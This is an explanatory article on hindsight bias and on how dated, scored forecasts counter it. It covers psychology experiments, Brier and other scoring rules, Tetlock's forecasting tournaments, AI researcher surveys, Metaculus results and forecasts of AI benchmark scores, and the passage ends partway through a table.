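# Recorded forecasts and scoring as remedies for hindsight bias in AI forecasting

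## Hindsight bias and the first scored forecasts, 1975–2015

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as having been more predictable than it was, and to misremember one's own forecasts to match. It is a persistent problem in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system does something new, people tend to believe that they had expected it, or that anyone could have, and often their only evidence is memory. One remedy is the recorded forecast, a prediction written down and dated before the outcome, with a probability or a range. Someone later resolves the forecast, by deciding what happened according to criteria fixed in advance, and then scores it.

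The remedy combines two lines of research that were not originally about AI. Starting in the 1970s, psychologists measured how much knowing an outcome biases people's judgment of the past. Somewhat later, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting and scoring experts' political forecasts, and between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence community funded a large tournament that also scored recorded forecasts.

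### Fischhoff's experiments

The experimental work starts with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Baruch Fischhoff, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a closing sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. All of them then gave each outcome a probability in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students:

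| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's such comparisons, which covered four events and several groups of students, students assigned a higher probability to the outcome they had been told, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also judged the evidence differently. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students rated the relevance of that fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they knew no outcome, and at 5.78 when they believed the British had won.

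A rise of this kind is not necessarily a mistake, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If a fifth draw comes up blue after two red and two blue draws, it is right to think blue more likely than before. The mistake is believing that one would have held the new opinion without knowing the outcome, and two further experiments in the 1975 paper tested for this. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of fellow students who had not known the outcome, and those who knew it themselves were off by 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8.

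Baruch Fischhoff's study with Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of forecasts they had actually made, rather than asking what they would have predicted. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow. Two weeks to six months later, they had to reproduce those numbers or, if they had forgotten them, put down the numbers they would have given. Then they marked which events they believed had happened.

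For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% when students recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% erred in the expected direction, toward lower probabilities, which could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered values. According to those lines, students who had forecast 20% remembered roughly 61% if they thought the event had happened, and roughly 20% if not. Some points on the lines rest on five or fewer judgments, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap between them is hard to explain by ordinary forgetting.

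Later work suggests that the effect is real and moderate. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome would give a higher answer than the average among those who don't. In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, an effect of nearly the same size, which they called small.

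Replications of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated its second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to reproduce the original result, and FORRT's entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2024. The evidence for the bias no longer depends on that one paper, but the average effect is moderate, so saying that people "always" think they knew it all along overstates it.

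### The three parts of the bias

In their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs separate three things that the early experiments did not distinguish. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), which researchers measure by comparing the forecast people recall with the one they gave. The second is inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world, which researchers usually measure by asking people whether they agree with statements such as that no other outcome was possible under the circumstances. The third is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about what one could have predicted oneself, which researchers also measure with ratings.

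The parts of hindsight bias have partly different sources. Misremembering occurs because new information merges with old in memory. The sense of inevitability comes from having a good causal story, and it grows stronger as the story gets better. Foreseeability is the part most susceptible to vanity. Roese and Vohs report that people who felt in control of a situation that went badly tend to claim that they could not have foreseen the outcome, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew it would happen.

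The parts of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted 7.2 points toward the outcome they had learned, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable that outcome was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points, respectively. A remedy that works on one part may therefore have no effect on the others.

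A written record directly corrects memory distortion. If a forecaster wrote down 20%, she did not say 50%, whatever she now recalls. The record does little to correct the belief that the event was inevitable, because a low forecast is not evidence of how likely the event was. She can still conclude that it was bound to happen and blame her 20% on poor judgment. The record only partly corrects the belief that the event was foreseeable. It refutes "I knew", but not "I should have known" or "anyone paying attention knew". The last claim is about other people, most of whom left no written forecasts to check.

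### Warnings, exercises and records

The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect". Kamin and Rachlinski tested such a warning in a 1995 legal experiment, which Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) recounts. Participants judged a city's decision not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge, and the instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Among participants who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A third group also learned of the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

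An exercise called "consider the opposite" works better. People explain how outcomes that did not occur could have occurred. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been true showed less bias, though they still showed some. But when people have to produce ten alternative explanations instead of two, they find it hard, take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched, and end up more biased. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. A counterfactual can also increase the bias by supplying a cause. For example, "if she had trained harder, she would have won" makes the defeat look more inevitable.

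People can partly set aside their knowledge of an outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered this to 49.22% when asked for a foresight view. This fits poorly with the 1975 result, in which students told to ignore an outcome barely managed to. Asking people for both views in turn may make the difference clear to them in a way that an instruction alone does not.

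Yudkowsky concluded from the failure of warnings that "you have to write down your predictions in advance". This is sensible, but the drawbridge experiment did not test it. No study seems to have tested it directly by comparing people who keep and reread dated forecasts with people who don't, on all three parts of the bias. The Nixon study provides partial evidence, because Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned 64 students who had made no forecast and had to reconstruct what they would have said about one or both trips. Their answers leaned toward the outcome about as often as those of the students who had given numerical forecasts. So stating a forecast gives little protection to people who never look at it again.

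More recent work concerns preregistration, in which scientists file their predictions before they see the data. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked in 2026 whether it protects researchers from hindsight bias, something they say the field had "taken for granted". According to the fifty-year review, helping people reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias. Recording why 20% seemed right at the time, along with the number itself, might therefore help, though this is still a guess.

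### Scoring a forecast

What a record certainly allows is a score that does not depend on memory. The usual one comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Always answering 50% earns 0.25.

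Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 20% chance, it happened, and she now remembers having said 50%. Her true score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, but from memory she would calculate (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, which is what a 50% forecast scores whatever happens. Fischhoff and Beyth argued that this kind of error does practical harm, because someone who remembers a 30% forecast as 50% resolves to be readier for 50% events and is again unprepared when an event she rates at 30% happens.

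The 0.64 does not show that 20% was a foolish forecast, because events with a true chance of 20% happen one time in five. If her 20% was exactly right, her expected score was 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. We can tell bad luck from bad judgment only by scoring her on a run of questions.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and p the number she states. Her expected score is

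q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting a number higher or lower than she believes raises her expected penalty. A penalty based on the unsquared distance from the outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would learn to exaggerate.

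The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. In the example above it is 1.61 for the true forecast and 0.69 for the remembered one. The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores 1 under Brier and infinity under the logarithmic rule. This is a practical concern, since students in the Nixon study believed that 10% of the events they had rated at 0% had happened. A tournament has reason to prefer Brier if it wants participants to stay in contention after being certain and wrong once.

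Calibration, which is different from accuracy, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule such as predicting "no change" that a forecaster should beat. If a type of event occurs one time in ten, a person who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better) without knowing anything about any particular case. An expert who scores 0.12 on the same questions does better than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than the person who always says 10%.

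### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock put experts to this test on a larger scale than anyone had tried before in politics. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts gave probabilities, so he could score their predictions. He had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

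*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. People often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than random guessing. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) notes that people who forecast outside their own field were no less accurate than the specialists. The differences that did appear were related to style of thought. Experts with a strong wish for definite answers, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than the more tentative foxes and were more likely to resist admitting mistakes.

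Tetlock and colleagues also list hindsight bias among the laboratory findings that held up in these professionals, although their article doesn't report how inaccurate the experts' recollections were. This finding is consistent with the later meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias. The experts also had poor conditions for learning. Nobody rewarded them for accuracy or trained them to use probabilities, and the feedback they received was slow and unclear.

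When a forecast failed, the experts could say that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it had not happened yet but would. Neither defence requires a faulty memory, since an expert can reread his forecast, agree that the event did not occur, and still hold that he was basically right. Wording too vague to be wrong is a separate way to avoid admitting error, because it leaves no definite forecast to score.

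Forecasters who claim to have been almost right sometimes are. A person who gave 80% to the fall of a government that fell a month after the deadline probably understood something. But people seldom count a forecast that barely came true as almost wrong. A recorded forecast with a deadline can be scored even if people still disagree about how close it was. The defence weakens with repetition, since a forecaster who missed on timing in forty questions out of fifty is bad at judging timing. Tetlock and colleagues expect the pressure to reconsider to build as the same side keeps losing in later rounds.

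### The intelligence tournament

The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence had described the Nixon experiment, including its figure of 84%, in a text for analysts. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Each year IARPA posed roughly 100 to 150 questions about definite events with closing dates, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015.

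Forecasters could revise their numbers at any time, and each forecast stood until they changed it. The score for a question was the average over all the days it was open, so being right early improved the score. The organisers used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it gives twice the score defined above.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Of its best combined daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the right side of 50%, and IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% of the advantage to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, about 10% to training, and about 10% to putting people in teams or prediction markets instead of having them work alone. The largest share, 35% over a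 plain average, came from a statistical algorithm that averaged the forecasts and then pushed the result away from 50%. The reasoning was that each person holds only part of the available information and is therefore more cautious than the group as a whole should be. Each year the project also moved its top 2% into elite teams. These "superforecasters", whose successors would later also forecast AI progress, kept their lead the following year.

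The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class (how often have leaders in this position fallen?), average independent estimates and watch for common biases. The project assigned forecasters to training or no training at random, so the comparison is fair. Trained forecasters scored 10 to 11% better than untrained ones in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. When trained forecasters reported which principles they had used, using comparison classes was associated with better scores. Post-mortems on old forecasts were associated with worse scores, probably because people hold them after a failure.

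The same data give less support to the idea that a scored record teaches forecasters by itself. Having taken part in an earlier year did not alone make forecasters significantly better than newcomers. Those who repeatedly returned to the same question did improve, which suggests that revising forecasts matters more than having a track record.

Calibration, however, was very good. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among people who had both training and a team. This is a large change from Tetlock's anonymous experts, but it can't be credited to scoring alone, because the volunteers, incentives and feedback were also different and the questions closed within months.

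An experiment in the fourth year came closer to isolating the effect of being scored. The project divided 1,850 forecasters into three groups. One was accountable only for results and received an accuracy score whenever one of its members' questions resolved, one was accountable only for the quality of its reasoning, and one was accountable for both. The project averaged the forecasts within each group and scored them from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The results group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the reasoning group 0.33. Forecasters who weren't held accountable scored 0.41, but the project had neither trained them nor assigned them at random, so that wider gap is weaker evidence.

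## Expert surveys and Metaculus: AI forecasts put on record from 2016

We can tell whether other people expected an advance only if someone asked them beforehand, because a forecaster's own record doesn't include their views. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will reach various abilities. The forecasting website Metaculus collects such forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and participants can revise theirs at any time.

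### How the surveys ask

The best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks some researchers how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others how likely HLMI is by three fixed dates. It then fits a curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions from the earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared over time.

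AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways that should have given the same result but didn't. Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The difference would affect any later score. If HLMI has not arrived by 2056, the 50% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.25 and the 30% forecast 0.09. If it has arrived, they will earn 0.25 and 0.49.

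The effect also appears in some of the survey's questions about narrower tasks. Researchers asked when there would be an even chance that AI could write a top-forty song said 10 years, but those asked for the chance within 10 years said 27.5%. AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they have to supply the probability, but Levermore (2023), who worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked ten tasks and found later forecasts in five, no difference in three and earlier forecasts in two.

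Changing the subject of the question matters even more. AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two should be close, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis, recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the range of individual responses along with any single year. It also finds that the result changes a good deal if the researchers' curves are combined using the median instead of the mean, which AI Impacts had used. Even with the answers on record, people can still choose afterwards which ones to quote.

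### When researchers changed their minds

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The year 2056, which some writers quote for 2016, is the 40-year answer alone. The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of occupations moved even further between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116.

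OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The results can't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, but they do show when it happened, so anyone who remembers the field's expected timelines shortening steadily since 2016 is mistaken. The surveys compare the answers of groups, with 738 researchers behind the 2022 figure and 2,778 behind the 2023 figure, so they can't show how many people revised their own view or rule out that a researcher who now says she expected all this in 2016 is right.

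The samples may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Where AI has progressed faster than the median forecast, this bias would strengthen the finding that researchers underestimated progress, since those who didn't respond probably expected even slower progress.

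None of the median forecast dates for HLMI has arrived yet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, a forecast that will look reasonable even if HLMI hasn't arrived by then. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. The surveyed researchers also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, among other things, build a payment-processing site from scratch and create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician.

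### Scoring 32 forecasts from 2016

Levermore did this for the 2016 survey. He took 32 narrow tasks and the median number of years that researchers had given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each. Here are six of them:

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Verdict in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Met |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | Not met |
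| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | Not met |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Met |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | Not met |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | Not met |

The researchers had forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Because nobody can observe what a lab could have done, Levermore looked for public evidence that an AI system had done the task by February 2023. That was 6.5 years after the survey, but he used the forecasts for 5.5 years because the definition allows a lab a year to do the work. His rule is stricter than the original definition. Researchers had given Angry Birds, a video game about knocking over towers, a 90% chance of being feasible within six years, and it counts as a miss even though the most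 likely reason is that no leading lab tried.

He then estimated a probability for each task at 5.5 years. When that date fell between two of the researchers' answers, he used the lower probability, and he rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. For example, the researchers gave the Python code task a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, so he used 10%. By his count, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and the researchers had expected about 9. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% on every task.

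An older copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* still gives the average score as 0.19, but the correct figure is 0.21. After readers disagreed with some of his verdicts, Levermore changed the one on the computer game StarCraft from met to not met, and the one on explaining one's play in a game from not met to met. The StarCraft change did not affect the average because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The other task had a 10% forecast, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

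Levermore also asked how the researchers would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier:

| Change to the researchers' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

He concluded that the researchers had been "pretty accurate" about the pace of progress. The larger shifts partly support him, but the smaller ones don't show much, since a single disputed verdict can produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.21 and 0.24.

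The score gives weaker evidence that researchers knew which tasks AI would achieve first. Giving every task the same 28%, which matches their overall expectation of about 9 of the 32, would have scored 0.216, almost exactly what the researchers scored. Drawing straight lines between their answers also gives about 0.22, so the rounding that Levermore suspected of penalising them unfairly made little difference. He got a much worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, but he did this only once. The average over all possible shuffles, using his rounding rule, is about 0.27. The researchers therefore had some idea of the order, though they missed a lot. The scoring assigned only 10% to six of the ten tasks that AI had achieved, and those six account for 4.86 of the total penalty of 6.80.

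### The ten-year forecasts and mathematics

Many more of these forecasts came due in 2026. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years after the survey. If these forecasts were well calibrated, AI should be able to do seven or eight of the 15 tasks by now. Levermore counted six that AI could do by February 2023, including writing Python code and transcribing speech as well as a typical person. That was more than three years before the forecast date, so the researchers were probably too cautious about this group.

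Researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to write a high-school essay by 2023. Levermore marked this as not met in February 2023, but current chatbots write such essays easily, so the forecast was roughly right. Other forecasts are still hard to resolve. Researchers gave a 90% chance that by 2026 a machine could fold laundry as well as people can, and checking this requires a fair comparison with people.

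The clearest miss is in mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could prove and generate theorems fit for top journals within ten years, and a 50% chance that it could by 2066. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that by July 2026, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, including on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The 2016 task also required AI to come up with the theorems, and a strict judge might doubt that this part was met. If the whole task counts as met, the 10% forecast scores 0.81.

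Later surveys came closer on theorems but not on the most famous problems. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top journals. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median forecast for such a problem was about 2054. Also in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

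The solution came about 28 years before the researchers' median date and less than two years after they had answered. This is good evidence against the claim that everyone in the field saw it coming. It doesn't show that nobody did, because a median doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. In a 2025 panel of experts, the most confident quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. A median date also can't be scored, since someone whose even-chance date was 2054 might have given a 2% or a 15% chance of a solution by 2026. Todd's forecast can be scored because it gave a probability and a deadline, 7% by the end of 2027, and its score is 0.86.

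### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On Metaculus, thousands of people forecast the same questions and can keep revising their answers until a question closes. In 2023 the site published two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good track records and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%, much as the Good Judgment Project had done.

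Every forecast is dated, so anyone can later look up what the crowd believed on a given day. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records the Metaculus medians for 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Forecasters gave a weak form of general AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and a strong form by 2040. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts earlier that year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2060. By late 2023 the surveyed researchers' date had moved up to 2047, still later than the 2040 that Metaculus forecasters had given for strong general AI a year before.

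The questions use different definitions, which may explain part of the gap. As of that same October day, superforecasters in a tournament on existential risks gave about a 21% chance of general AI by 2050. The answer to their question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that such an AI existed.

Like the intelligence tournament, Metaculus averages a question's score over the time it was open. Suppose the crowd says 40% for one month and 80% for the next two, and the event happens. The two forecasts score 0.36 and 0.04, and the second counts twice as much, so the result is (0.36 + 2 × 0.04)/3, or about 0.15.

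Many AI questions ask for a date or an amount, and here forecasters draw a whole probability curve. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It first rescales the range of permitted answers to run from 0 to 1. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of x or less, and o is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

where 1{o ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast: will the outcome be x or less? The CRPS averages the Brier scores of all these questions. For someone who is certain of a single value, it equals the distance between that value and the outcome. If she is sure of 0.6 and the answer is 0.5, she scores 0.1. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the outcome lies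 in the middle and 0.333 if it lies at either end.

### The dispute over "near chance"

In its 2023 review, Metaculus scored all its resolved questions in four AI categories. There were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. Lower scores are better:

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
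|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% on every yes-or-no question and an even spread on every numerical one. Weighting people by their track record and pushing the combined forecast toward the extremes helped on yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on numerical ones. The crowd was already overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and pushing an overconfident forecast further makes it worse.

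A critic had described Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts on AI as "near chance", based on a score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its questions. It also argued that 0.207 is respectable for hard questions, since even someone who knows an event's true probability should expect a worse score when that probability is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

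The simulation shows that the crowd may have been well calibrated, but this doesn't refute the critic, because well-calibrated forecasts can still be near chance. A constant forecast of 50% is also an easy baseline to beat, since most things that people ask about in advance may well not happen. If 29% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who always said 29% would have scored about 0.206 without knowing anything about AI. A fair test would compare the crowd's 0.207 with the score from always forecasting the actual share of "yes" answers.

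The numerical results are more convincing. An average of 0.096 is what a forecaster would get by confidently naming values that missed by about a tenth of the permitted range. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions to see how much luck could matter, and the crowd did as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time. The Community Prediction beat the baseline by 44% on numerical questions and by 17% on yes-or-no questions, which fits Metaculus's conclusion that forecasters did better on the numerical ones. The raw scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because many of the thresholds inside a CRPS are easy, such as whether a model will score above 1% on a test, and they lower the average for everyone, including the baseline.

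Scores on different sets of yes-or-no questions can't be compared directly either. If another group of forecasters scored 0.15 on its own AI questions, that would look much better than the Metaculus crowd's 0.207 or the surveyed researchers' 0.21, but the questions might have been easier. Someone who knew the true probabilities would expect to score 0.24 on events with a 40% chance and about 0.13 on events with a 15% chance. A forecaster who said 25% for every event in the second set would expect to score 0.14, which looks far better than the 0.24 that perfect judgment would earn on the first. A fair comparison of AI forecasters requires giving them all the same questions at the same time.

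## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, 2021–2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, so an organiser can ask many people to predict the highest score that any system will have reached by a certain date. The answer is a number, usually available within a year or two, and nobody has to judge what a lab could have done if it had tried. Since 2021, these forecasts have mostly been too low, though by very different amounts. The benchmarks have also been less fixed than the definition suggests.

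### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in videos and whether it can recognise images that someone has altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The prize money came to $5,000 per benchmark. These are the results for the first year:

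| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast, because the best system scored 6.9% when the contest began.

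The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended on a single day. The 50.3% came from the language model Minerva, whose developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the deadline. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The next year's results confirmed that the 2021 forecasters had underestimated progress. They had expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score was 69.6%.

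Steinhardt concluded in 2022 that the typical machine learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. He based this on his own surprise and some conversations, and had no recorded forecasts from researchers to check it against. He therefore recorded his own forecasts for the following year and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so neither was far from what he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

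This time he also had written forecasts from AI experts in a separate tournament, and he ranked the experts above that tournament's superforecasters. The ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. Still, it reversed his impression from the year before. He suggested that experts who choose to record forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't, and that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, which people put less effort into than a formal forecast with some money at stake.

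Steinhardt had published his reasons along with his numbers, so he could check those too. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements that he thought might plausibly add 14 points in total. The actual gain was 18. By his own estimate he had identified most of the causes, but he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. The result fell near the 41st percentile of his forecast, so the numbers alone would have given him no reason to look for that mistake.

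Steinhardt's readers then disagreed about what counts as a MATH score. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs scored 84.3%. One reader said that a comment on a Metaculus question had ruled out calculators in early 2022, because many competition problems become easy if a machine can try a thousand answers. Another reader found no such rule in the text of the question Steinhardt had linked to.

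### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts whom Steinhardt ranked had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

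| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
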